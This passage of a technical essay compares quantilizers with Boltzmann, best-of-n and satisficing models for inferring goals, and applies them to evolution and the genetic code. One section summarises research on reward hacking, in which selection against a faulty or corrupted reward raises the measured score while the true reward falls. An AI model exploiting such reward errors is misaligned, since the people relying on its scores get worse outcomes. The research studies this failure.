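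Now suppose Alice takes a lime instead of the tomato. We can still rank sequences by how many red things they contain, and 3,720 contain at least three. The weight of "pick red things" falls to about 1, no better than that of the exact list. One mistake in four picks makes the goal about 31 times less likely relative to the list but doesn't rule it out. Kosoy suspects that a utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, and thinks it may be possible to resolve this arbitrarily or by being cautious.

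Soto expects the complexity penalty to favour a user's values over a version that includes their shortcomings and biases, because the biases are supposedly more complex. This is plausible for unpredictable slips like Alice's lime, but less convincing for systematic biases (such as being most impatient about short delays), which take few bits to state and affect many decisions.

### The preferences of a physical structure

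Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks a similar question for ethical reasons. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, so applying it requires a way to tell what a physical object prefers. Oesterheld models worlds as cells whose values change according to a fixed rule. A *structure* is an arrangement of values on a finite set of cells, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world.

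To find the preferences of a structure, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose it in order to maximize a utility function u. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. P(structure | u) is the probability that an "approximately rational" agent would choose this structure if it wanted to maximize u. As in the top-fraction model, no agent needs to have actually chosen the structure. Oesterheld says that there is only the structure, with no true intentions to discover.

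If a structure is good for u but many others are equally good, each gets only a small share of the probability. Entropy, for example, increases with or without most structures, so we shouldn't conclude that increasing it is their goal. In the top-fraction model, q plays this role.

How much a flaw matters depends on what "approximately rational" means, which Oesterheld leaves open. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best structure with probability 1, which brings back the exact-optimum model and its infinite penalty for one mistake. We could instead assume that the agent chooses like a quantilizer, so that P(structure | u) is γ/q above the cut and 0 below it. If we use K(u) as the code length of the utility function, the negative log posterior then equals the code length of the top-fraction model for a given q, up to a constant. We would still have to fix q beforehand or average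 over its values, because otherwise the probabilities would again sum to more than 1.

Oesterheld's method also covers objects that don't want anything. For these, the most probable utility functions should be constant, rating every history equally. If we model the agent in this method as a quantilizer, a constant utility function gives it no reason to prefer any structure, so its choice follows γ. A constant utility function therefore corresponds to a description without an objective, and another utility function becomes more probable only if it saves more bits than it adds. The method sums the value of a history under all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of selecting one function, so a flawed structure can have a mixture of preferences.

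### Agents that sometimes take the wrong step

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe a system that receives inputs and produces actions. We can describe it as a *device*, by giving a rule for how it reacts to each input, or as an *agent*, by giving a goal and working out which actions would achieve it. A stone is easiest to describe as a device. AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go well without searching ahead, and the goal of winning is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

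The method gives each of the two descriptions a prior probability of one half. It combines all the available devices into one probability distribution and all the agents into another, then compares how probable each makes the observed behaviour. In the general version, a device or a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ.

The agents are only approximately rational. At each step, an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Instead of choosing a value for ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If an agent makes k mistakes in T steps, the resulting code length is

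log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, k) + the bits that pick an action at each step,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The first term states the number of mistakes and the second says when they happened. The last part specifies which wrong action the agent took at each mistake, and which of the best actions it took at other steps if several were equally good. This is an exact optimum with a list of corrections, except that the model works out the best action afresh from wherever the last mistake has led.

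Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. The code lengths below are theirs, converted to bits. The column for listing the moves uses two bits per move.

| Behaviour | Listing the moves | As a device | As an agent |
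|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 50 | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps | 132 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 200 | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The triangle's path is almost twice as long as the shortest path to the blue balloon, which takes 36 steps. The path still looks like an agent's, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple rule for reacting to walls explains the path well.

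For the random moves, the method gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device. But the device and agent descriptions are both longer than a plain list of the moves, so neither captures a pattern. The method's result doesn't show this because it only compares devices with agents, while a compression account includes the list as a third option.

What looks like a series of mistakes is sometimes a change of goal. In one run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns around before reaching it and goes to the green one. With a single goal, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, while the device description takes 93.0. Allowing occasional changes of goal reduces the agent description to 43.7 bits. One simple assumption about the process behind the behavior can therefore account for many apparent mistakes.

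Like Kosoy, Orseau and colleagues have to deal with computation that isn't penalized. If running time doesn't count, a device can contain a planning program, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest penalizing devices for running time. But their model doesn't penalize agents for the computation that planning takes, so this change could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

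The driver who missed house 4 on the ten-house street shows how counting mistakes differs from ranking results. House 4 was the best next stop after house 3, and again after houses 5 and 6, so one oversight counts as three mistakes. It would have counted as only one if the driver had gone back right after house 5. With nine decisions before the last, unavoidable stop, the driver's route takes about 19 bits under the method of Orseau and colleagues, not counting the objective. The top-fraction model takes about 14 bits, including q rounded up to a power of two.

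The table compares these accounts with the top-fraction model.

| Account | Object described | Base distribution | Treatment of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | The state of the world, in a code derived from a given utility function | None stated | Flaws make the expected code length greater than the minimum |
| Kosoy's g | A policy | Simpler policies have more weight | Flaws allow more policies, often simpler ones, to do as well, which lowers g |
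| *PreDCA* | The policy of a program | A chosen distribution ξ, possibly favouring simple policies | Flaws increase the share of policies that do at least as well |
| Oesterheld | A physical structure at one moment | Left open | Depends on the meaning of "approximately rational" |
| Orseau and colleagues | A sequence of actions | None; the comparison is with devices | Each action that is not the best counts as a mistake, however much it costs |
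| Top-fraction model | Any state of a system | A chosen distribution γ | Flaws enlarge the top set, so it takes more bits to pick out the state |

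## How does the top-fraction model differ from other models of incomplete optimization?

To infer a goal from imperfect behaviour, we have to assume how imperfect choices are distributed. The top-fraction model is one such assumption. The Boltzmann model instead makes better states exponentially more likely, best-of-n takes the best of n random draws, and satisficing accepts any state above a fixed score. All four start from a base distribution γ, but they can give very different descriptions of the same system.

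### Four models of one van

In the earlier example of the van with ten possible routes, γ is how often human drivers choose each route, and the objective f is negative travel time. The top-fraction model gives each route x above the cut a probability of γ(x)/q. Here q = 0.2, so the cut falls exactly between routes D and E.

The Boltzmann model is

P(x) = γ(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 it is γ, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer. The table uses β = 0.346 per minute, which gives the same average trip as the top-fraction model.

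For best-of-n, let F(x) be the probability that a draw from γ is no better than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it is worse. The best draw is x if all n draws are no better than x but not all are worse. So, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive for language models,

P(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

A satisficer accepts any route that scores at least t. If it draws routes from γ until it finds an acceptable one, it chooses each acceptable route x with probability P(x) = γ(x)/w, where w is the total probability of the acceptable routes under γ. Here the driver accepts any route that takes up to three hours, so w = 0.4.

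| Route | Minutes | γ | Top fraction, q = 0.2 | Boltzmann, β = 0.346 | Best of 5 | Satisficing, up to 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 1% | 5% | 16.6% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| B | 172 | 2% | 10% | 16.6% | 9.2% | 5% |
| C | 174 | 5% | 25% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| D | 176 | 12% | 60% | 25.0% | 33.1% | 30% |
| E | 179 | 20% | 0% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 50% |
| F | 182 | 20% | 0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0% |
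| G | 186 | 15% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| H | 191 | 12% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| I | 198 | 8% | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% |
| J | 210 | 5% | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% |
| Average | | 184.3 min | 174.8 min | 174.8 min | 176.2 min | 176.9 min |

The satisficing column is identical to the one a quantilizer with q = 0.4 would produce, so we can't tell from a single route whether a driver is satisficing or drawing from a top fraction. The two models' predictions differ when circumstances change. If roadworks add five minutes to every route, the other three columns stay the same, but the satisficing column changes because only A, B and C still take under three hours, and the acceptable share falls from 40 to 8 percent. If the roadworks add 15 minutes, no route is acceptable and the satisficing model makes no prediction.

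The models also differ in how much they can raise the probability of a single route. The top-fraction model multiplies it by at most 1/q, which is 5 here. Best-of-5 has the same limit, because a route can win only if it is among the five draws, and the chance of that is at most 5γ(x). The Boltzmann model makes route A 16.6 times as likely as it is among human drivers. If route A has the low bridge, the expected damage is $166 under the Boltzmann model, compared with $50 under the top-fraction model with the same average trip. Boltzmann choice therefore has no cost bound like the one for quantilizers, unless we can bound the scores.

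### The closest distribution to γ

The top-fraction and Boltzmann models each follow from changing γ as little as possible to fit one fact about the system. The usual measure of the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖γ) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/γ(x)).

This is the average number of bits we save by using a code built for P instead of one built for γ, when the states come from P. It is zero if P = γ and positive otherwise.

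Suppose the fact is that the state lies in some set S. Let γ_S be γ restricted to S and rescaled, so that γ_S(x) = γ(x)/γ(S). For any distribution P confined to S,

D(P‖γ) = D(P‖γ_S) + log₂(1/γ(S)).

The last term doesn't depend on P, so the divergence is smallest when P = γ_S. Romano (2026), in *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics*, gives this result for any restriction of the possible states. If S is the top fraction q, the closest distribution is the top-fraction model, and its divergence is log₂(1/q).

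If the fact is an average score instead, the closest distribution is the Boltzmann model. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, has a short proof. The logarithm of P_β(x)/γ(x) is βf(x) minus a constant, so its average depends only on the average score. Any P with the same average score as P_β therefore satisfies

D(P‖γ) = D(P‖P_β) + D(P_β‖γ),

and the first term on the right is positive unless P = P_β. In the table, the top-fraction and Boltzmann models both average 174.8 minutes. Their divergences from γ are 2.32 and 1.65 bits, and the difference of 0.67 bits is the divergence between the two models.

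The Boltzmann form also describes an agent for whom deliberation takes effort. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models a person who maximizes expected utility minus a penalty proportional to the divergence from their habitual choices. The solution is γ(x) exp(κU(x)), rescaled, where a larger κ means that deliberation takes less effort. Dymetman lists fields that arrived at this formula separately, including control theory and the fine-tuning of language models.

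With one finished system, we know its rank and its score but not the average score of the process behind it. The Boltzmann model that fits best has an average equal to the observed score, so it treats the system as typical. The best-fitting top-fraction model puts the system at the cut, which makes it the worst that could have happened. Even so, the top-fraction model never gives the single observed state a longer code. Let s be the share of γ that does at least as well as x. The sum Z includes all of those states, each with a factor of at least exp(βf(x)), so Z ≥ s × exp(βf(x)) and

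exp(βf(x)) / Z ≤ 1/s.

The left side is the factor by which the Boltzmann model raises the probability of x, and the right side is the same factor for the top-fraction model with q = s. For a driver who took route D, the top-fraction model saves 2.32 bits and the best Boltzmann model saves about 1.1, not counting the bits needed to state q or β. If we judge models by compression, this is a reason to prefer the top-fraction model when there is only one system to describe.

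The choice between the top-fraction and Boltzmann models matters less for systems with many similar parts. Suppose there are 1,000 switches, each on or off with equal probability under γ, scored by how many are on. A draw from the states with at least 600 switches on will typically have about 602 on, because higher counts quickly become rarer. A draw from a Boltzmann model with an average of 600 will typically have between about 585 and 615 on. The models' divergences from γ are 32.8 and 29.0 bits, respectively. Romano describes the corresponding result in physics, where fixing the energy of a large system and fixing only its average energy usually lead to the same large-scale predictions. This agreement can fail when several quite different scores have comparable probability.

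### Rankings and scales

The top-fraction model uses only the ranking of the options. If we replace travel time with its square, its logarithm or the fuel bill, the probability of each route doesn't change as long as the routes stay in the same order. Best-of-n has the same property, and so does satisficing if we convert the minimum score in the same way.

The Boltzmann model's predictions stay the same only under linear changes of scale. Measuring in hours instead of minutes, for example, just multiplies β by 60. But if the company pays a bonus worth ten minutes for finishing in 170 minutes, route A's probability rises from 17 to 86 percent with the same β, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

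This is a sensible prediction for a driver who knows about the bonus, and the top-fraction model does not make it. But we often have a ranking and no natural scale. We may be confident that one eye sees better than another without knowing how much better. To use a Boltzmann model, we then have to invent a scale, and a flexible enough scale can fit almost any set of frequencies that favours better states over worse ones. In some cases theory supplies the scale, as in population genetics, where certain models of selection lead to a Boltzmann-like formula.

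Best-of-n lies between the two because its weights are exponential but depend only on ranks. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a language model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, describes best-of-n as reweighting the base distribution. If each state is rare, the weight is close to n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(x) is the share of γ that x equals or beats. This is a Boltzmann model with β = n − 1 and ln F(x) in place of the score.

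Taking the best of n draws from γ is close to drawing from the top 1/n, but not the same. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling many times and returning the top output. A commonly used formula gives the divergence of best-of-n from γ as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, compared with ln(1/q) for the top fraction q. For n = 1,000 and q = 1/1,000, that is 8.5 bits against 10.0. The best of 1,000 draws is on average in the top 1/1,001, while a draw from the top 1/1,000 is on average in the top 1/2,000. A quantilizer needs q ≈ 2.7/1,000 to match the divergence of best-of-1,000.

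Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence cannot exceed one bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the van with n = 5, the formula gives 1.17 bits, and the true value is 1.13.

Best-of-n also differs from satisficing, which redraws until the score reaches a threshold. Best-of-n gives better results for a given divergence, but satisficing gives better results for a given number of draws. In the table, best-of-5 has a faster average trip than the satisficer and a smaller divergence (1.13 bits against 1.32). But drawing until a route falls in the top fifth also takes five draws on average, and the resulting trip averages 174.8 minutes, compared with 176.2 for best-of-5.

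The best method can depend on whether we judge by scores or by ranks. Recent theoretical work found best-of-n suboptimal in expected reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead judge it by its win rate in pairwise comparisons, and prove that the earlier alternatives are the suboptimal ones on this measure.

### A sharp cut and a flat top

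The main weaknesses of the top-fraction model are that probability drops abruptly to zero at the cutoff and that options above the cutoff get no extra probability for being better. In the table, route D has a probability of 60 percent, and route E, which takes three minutes longer, has a probability of zero.

These weaknesses matter a lot when we observe the same process repeatedly. Suppose a driver takes route A on nine days and route F on the tenth. A single top-fraction model needs a q of at least 0.6 to allow F, so it saves only 7 bits over the ten days, while a Boltzmann model with β = 0.85 saves 45 bits.

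We can soften both by drawing q afresh each day, with equal chances for the ten cuts in the table. Every route then has some probability, and faster routes get more than slower ones, because a fast route is above the cut more often and shares the probability with fewer routes when the cut is high. This mixture saves 35 bits over the ten days without fitting anything to the driver. We have to redraw q each day because, if one q applied to all ten days, the single bad day would still rule out every small value.

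Best-of-n is itself a mixture of this kind. Leaving ties aside, once we know the second-best of the n draws, the best is a random draw from the part of γ that beats it. So best-of-n is a quantilizer whose q is the fraction of γ that beats the second-best draw. This q follows a Beta(2, n − 1) distribution, with an average of 2/(n + 1), or one third for n = 5.

The Boltzmann model is also a mixture over q, as is any model in which the ratio P(x)/γ(x) never rises as we go down the ranking. The weight on each cut is the share of γ above it times the drop in the ratio there. Between D and E, the Boltzmann ratio drops from 2.08 to 0.74, and multiplying that drop by 0.2, the share of γ above the cut, gives 27 percent. The Boltzmann column describes a driver who draws from the top 20 percent on 27 percent of days, from the top 40 percent on 19 percent of days, and so on. In all three models, optimization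 favours the top of the ranking. They differ in how much q varies and in whether that variation depends on the scores or only on the ranks.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build a measure of goals on the Boltzmann model. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict it. For a given utility function, they consider every average utility that an agent could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. In a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies for different values of β. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent than a uniformly random policy does:

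MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions)].

In their example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best policy predicts it perfectly, so MEG is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. With only two options, the choice between MEG's model and a quantilizer makes no difference, because a quantilizer with a uniform γ and q = 0.625 also gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.5/0.625 = 80 percent.

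MEG doesn't change under linear rescaling of the utility function, because β adjusts, but it can change under other rescalings that preserve the order of utilities. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 as well.

The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent crosses from one top corner to the other. The top row between the corners is a cliff, and a wind blows the agent towards it 30 percent of the time. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering the cliff, and loses 1 for any other square. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for this reward and for the utility function over squares that a small neural network found to fit the behaviour best. The figures are in natural units.

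| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The first row shows that the search is imperfect, because the best utility function should score at least as high as the actual reward. Measured goal-directedness falls sharply, from 37.8 to 2.4, when one action in ten is random. This is probably because a Boltzmann agent makes minor mistakes much more often than serious ones, whereas these agents are as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. The model used by Orseau and colleagues, in which every wrong action is equally likely, would fit such slips better. Here the assumption about errors affects the measurement more than the errors themselves would suggest.

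A second test measured optimal policies as the goal was enlarged. MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal provides less evidence that the agent is aiming at it, much as a larger q saves fewer bits. MEG for the best utility found stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and aiming at only those squares is harder than aiming at the whole goal.

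MEG doesn't penalize complicated utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues exclude contrived goals like those from Shah's recipe by restricting the variables the utility function can depend on, for example to states instead of actions. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this choice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The dependence on variables doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because specifying the variables gives MEG a definite value, just as specifying γ does for bits of optimization.

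Later work separates lack of ability from lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. A language model that is bad at measuring blocks can't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 by doing its best. The four models of the van don't make this distinction, because a small β or a large q could reflect either cause. Behaviour alone identifies a goal only under conditions that are unlikely to hold for language models, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses evidence from inside the model, extracting a navigating agent's representation of its surroundings and its plans.

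### When many bad options score well

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which softmax, the Boltzmann model with a uniform γ, performs far worse than a quantilizing agent. In the example, an agent can reach two states. The first has a true and observed reward just below 1. The second has a true reward of 0, but a faulty sensor makes its observed reward 1. One action leads to the first state, and all the others lead to the second.

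With 100 actions, an observed reward of 0.9 in the good state and β = 2, a softmax agent takes the good action less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering β barely helps, since even a completely random agent takes it only 1 percent of the time. The quantilizing agent picks at random among states with an observed reward above a threshold. Both states qualify, so it goes to the good state half the time.

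The agents in the example differ in more than their selection rule, however, because the softmax agent chooses among actions and the quantilizing agent chooses among states. A softmax agent that chose between the two states would pick the good one 45 percent of the time. A quantilizer that drew from the top half of the 100 actions would never pick the good one, because all 99 bad actions rank higher. The base distribution therefore explains most of the difference between the agents. The quantilizing agent's threshold is also a fixed score, which makes it a satisficer in the terms used here. An agent that drew from the top half of the states would always choose the bad state.

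Everitt and colleagues also ran the agents on a grid of 25 tiles for a million steps, 100 times each. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, softmax averaged a true reward of 0.11 and an ordinary learning agent 0.01, while the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. Randomizing over high-scoring states helps only if most of them are good, and with one goal tile the quantilizing agents' average ranged from 0.38 with a low threshold to 0.05 with a high one.

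The same problem now arises when people select among the outputs of trained models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a *hacking threshold*, the strength of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the measured reward keeps rising. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer rule on models that control robots. The rule draws one of 75 candidate actions with Boltzmann probabilities instead of always taking the best-scoring one. Without selection, the rate of safely completed tasks was 43.8 percent. The better settings raised it by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single β was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

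## Do evolved systems look like draws from a top fraction?

A farmer who breeds only from the best half of a herd applies a top-fraction rule, which breeders call *truncation selection*. If offspring were exact copies of their parents, the top-fraction model would describe the result of any number of rounds. In practice, sex, mutation and chance make the result closer to the Boltzmann model. The top-fraction model is more useful for a system that evolved only once, such as the genetic code.

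### What repeated selection produces

Suppose a grower ranks a large field of potato plants by yield and replants only from the best half. Potatoes grown from tubers are clones, so if yield depends only on genes, the next crop is a random sample from the top half of the first. Another round gives the top quarter. If the grower keeps a share p in each of t rounds, the final crop comes from the top pᵗ of the original field, and the bits of optimization add up to t × log₂(1/p). Ten rounds of keeping the best half give 10 bits. But cloning creates no new varieties, so a field that starts with 1,000 different varieties has only the best one left after about ten rounds.

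The sum doesn't work for animals, because each offspring mixes the genes of two parents. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* (Barton and Paixão, 2013) describes the standard model from animal breeding, in which very many genes each have a tiny effect on a trait. Suppose the trait follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Breeding from the best half raises the average by 0.8. After a few generations of random mating, the spread around the new average is the same as it was before selection, so about one animal in five is worse than the original average, although none of the selected parents was.

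Mixing also produces animals better than any of the parents. If the herd is very large, ten rounds raise the average by 8 standard deviations. The original herd would produce an animal that good about once in 10¹⁵ births, so the average animal now has about 50 bits of optimization, compared with 10 bits after ten rounds with clones.

This herd is as varied as the original one, so it does not look like a draw from the top 2⁻⁵⁰. Animals drawn that way would cluster just above the cut, on average only about an eighth of a standard deviation above it. The herd fits the Boltzmann model exactly, because multiplying a bell curve, exp(−z²/2), by exp(βz) and rescaling gives the same curve moved up by β. A breeder who applies a top-fraction rule in every generation therefore ends up with a Boltzmann herd, with β equal to 0.8 times the number of rounds.

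In a small herd, useful gene variants can disappear by chance, a process called *genetic drift*. Strict selection makes this worse because it leaves fewer parents. Barton and Paixão calculate that a breeder who can raise only a fixed total number of animals, in herds of constant size, should keep the best 27 percent in each generation. Their model came close in selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, where the improvement over 50 generations was about 10 to 20 percent below its prediction.

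Mutation supplies new variants, but harmful mutations lower a population's average fitness. As a rough rule, the fractional drop equals the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring. If one newborn in twenty carries such a mutation, average fitness settles about 5 percent below the best, however long selection continues.

### Why evolution tends towards a Boltzmann distribution

Natural selection usually has no cut-off, since fitter organisms simply leave more offspring. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that in an infinitely large population without mutation, a variant x with growth rate f(x) has a share after time t proportional to its original share times exp(t × f(x)). This is a Boltzmann model in which β is time. They call truncation selection "very coarse" because it treats all survivors alike.

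Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out the long-run result when mutation, selection and drift all act on a finite population. They assume that mutations are rare enough for each one to take over the population or disappear before the next arrives. In one standard model, N individuals reproduce and die one at a time. A mutant that is r times as fit as the others takes over with probability

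(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

In a large population, a mutant with a 1 percent advantage therefore succeeds only about 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that variant B is r times as fit as variant A. Dividing the probability that B replaces A by the probability that A replaces B gives rᴺ⁻¹. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the population spends rᴺ⁻¹ times as long in state B as in state A. Over all variants, this gives

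P(x) ∝ f(x)ᴺ⁻¹ = exp((N − 1) ln f(x)),

which is a Boltzmann model with the logarithm of fitness as the objective and β = N − 1. (If mutation favours some variants, γ is the distribution that mutation alone would produce.) In a population of 101, a variant that is 1 percent fitter is 2.7 times as common in the long run as its rival. In a population of 1,001, it is about 21,000 times as common.

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) argues that biologists should not model genetic drift as thermal noise borrowed from physics. This is a fair objection to models that assume the Boltzmann form from the start, but it does not apply to Sella and Hirsh's model, which derives that form from births, deaths and mutations.

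Their distribution describes many populations, or one population over a very long time. For a single outcome, such as one day's van route, the top-fraction code is still at least as short.

### How rare is the genetic code?

Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acids. Genes specify each amino acid with a *codon*, a sequence of three bases drawn from the four bases A, C, G and U. The genetic code assigns each of the 64 codons to an amino acid or a stop signal, and nearly all organisms share a standard code. Cells sometimes misread one base of a codon, but the standard code limits the damage because codons that differ by one base often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones.

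Biologists measure this robustness with a cost function. For a code a, which assigns the amino acid a(c) to codon c, the cost is

Φ(a) = (1/64) Σ p(c′|c) × d(a(c), a(c′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of codons that differ by one base. The factor p(c′|c) is the relative probability of misreading c as c′, and d is the harm of the wrong amino acid. The usual choice for d is the squared difference in *polar requirement*, which measures how strongly an amino acid interacts with water.

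Haig and Hurst treated all single-base errors as equally likely and found that about one random code in 10,000 beats the standard one. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, Freeland and Hurst (1998) gave more weight to the errors they believed cells make more often. For example, they gave misreadings of the third base a weight of 1 and some second-base errors a weight of 0.1. With these weights, only one random code in a million beat the standard one.

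In both studies, the random codes keep the standard code's blocks of codons and shuffle the 20 amino acids among them, which gives 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, also kept the number of codons for each amino acid fixed. Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, instead let almost any codon stand for any amino acid, as long as all 20 appeared. They found none better than the standard code among ten billion random codes of this kind, so they used a sampling method that favors rare codes that perform well and then corrects for that bias.

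| Study | Random codes | Cost of an error | Share that beats the standard code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haig and Hurst | Shuffled blocks | Polar requirement, equal weights | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| Freeland and Hurst | Shuffled blocks | Polar requirement, unequal weights | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Novozhilov and colleagues | Blocks and codon numbers fixed | Polar requirement, unequal weights | 4 in 1,000,000 | 18 |
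| Novozhilov and colleagues | Blocks and codon numbers fixed | Loss of protein stability, unequal weights | 1.6 in 1,000,000 | 19 |
| Omachi and colleagues | Nearly unrestricted | Polar requirement, unequal weights | 1 in 10²⁰ | 66 |

Changing the base distribution produces the largest increase, from 20 to 66 bits, mostly because the standard code has blocks at all. Novozhilov and colleagues attribute the blocks to the ribosome, the machine that reads codons, because it checks the third base of each codon less strictly. If they are right, the 66-bit figure overstates the effect of selection, since the ribosome would have produced the blocks anyway. Omachi and colleagues reply that some organisms use slightly different codes that break the blocks.

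The effect of the cost function can also depend on the base distribution. An earlier study had found that the standard code appears up to a thousand times rarer when errors in common amino acids are weighted more heavily. Novozhilov and colleagues found no such effect, because their random codes give each amino acid the same number of codons as the standard code does.

On the compression account, the seven bits that Freeland and Hurst gained by weighting errors count in full only if the weights have independent support. Otherwise we have to subtract the bits it takes to state them. The biologist David Ardell, who reviewed the paper by Novozhilov and colleagues, thought the evidence for the weights was weak because much of it came from a single codon. He also objected to using the code itself to choose between cost functions. Novozhilov and colleagues denied doing this, but they wrote in the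 paper that they picked the version that best separated the standard code from random ones. The 18 and 19 bits in the table are therefore somewhat too high.

### Is the code partly optimized?

Novozhilov and colleagues also tried to improve the standard code by repeatedly making whichever swap between blocks of codons improved it most, until no swap helped. The standard code needed nine swaps to reach a local optimum, and random codes needed 19 on average. Random codes typically matched the original standard code after about eight swaps. By the end, 81 percent were better than the original, and half were better than its improved version.

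Novozhilov and colleagues conclude that the standard code is a random code that evolution took about halfway up a peak of moderate height. It looks much closer to the top on the cost function, where lower is better. Random codes average 6.87, the standard code scores 2.65, and its local optimum scores about 2.2, so the code has covered 91 percent of the distance. But it has only 18 bits, while the best of their 10¹⁹ codes would have 63. Wnętrzak, Błażej and colleagues (2018), in *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, likewise found that the code compares much better with random codes than with the best codes a search can find. Both comparisons can hold because a one-in-a-million code can still have trillions of codes better than it.

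Ardell doubted that evolution could have swapped whole blocks, since that would have changed nearly every protein at once. Novozhilov and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model, and suggest that the same difficulty stopped the code from improving further, an idea that goes back to Francis Crick's description of the code as a "frozen accident". The objection affects explanations of how the code evolved, but doesn't change its rank among possible codes.

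The top-fraction model also predicts that the standard code is a typical member of its top set. Omachi and colleagues found that codes about as robust as the standard one fall into four families, which contain 44, 31, 23 and 3 percent of them. The standard code belongs to the family with 23 percent, so it passes this rough test.

Simulated evolution did not sample the four families in proportion to their sizes. In each of 100,000 runs, Omachi and colleagues started with 100 random codes and, for 500 generations, kept the better half and refilled the population with mutated copies. Up to 30 percent of the results fell into the smallest family, ten times its share. Many mediocre codes lie on the slopes leading to that family, and populations that started climbing there rarely crossed to another peak. A top-fraction model is therefore slightly wrong about these results. Correcting the proportions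 of the families would save at most about 0.7 bits per code on average, compared with 66 bits of optimization, though there may be further biases within each family.

The standard code's flaws are not entirely random either. Many of the most harmful errors in Novozhilov and colleagues' analysis involve arginine, which sits next to several very different amino acids in the code. Some biologists think that arginine joined the code late, and this would explain the flaws without adding anything to the objective.

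### A second objective and an experiment

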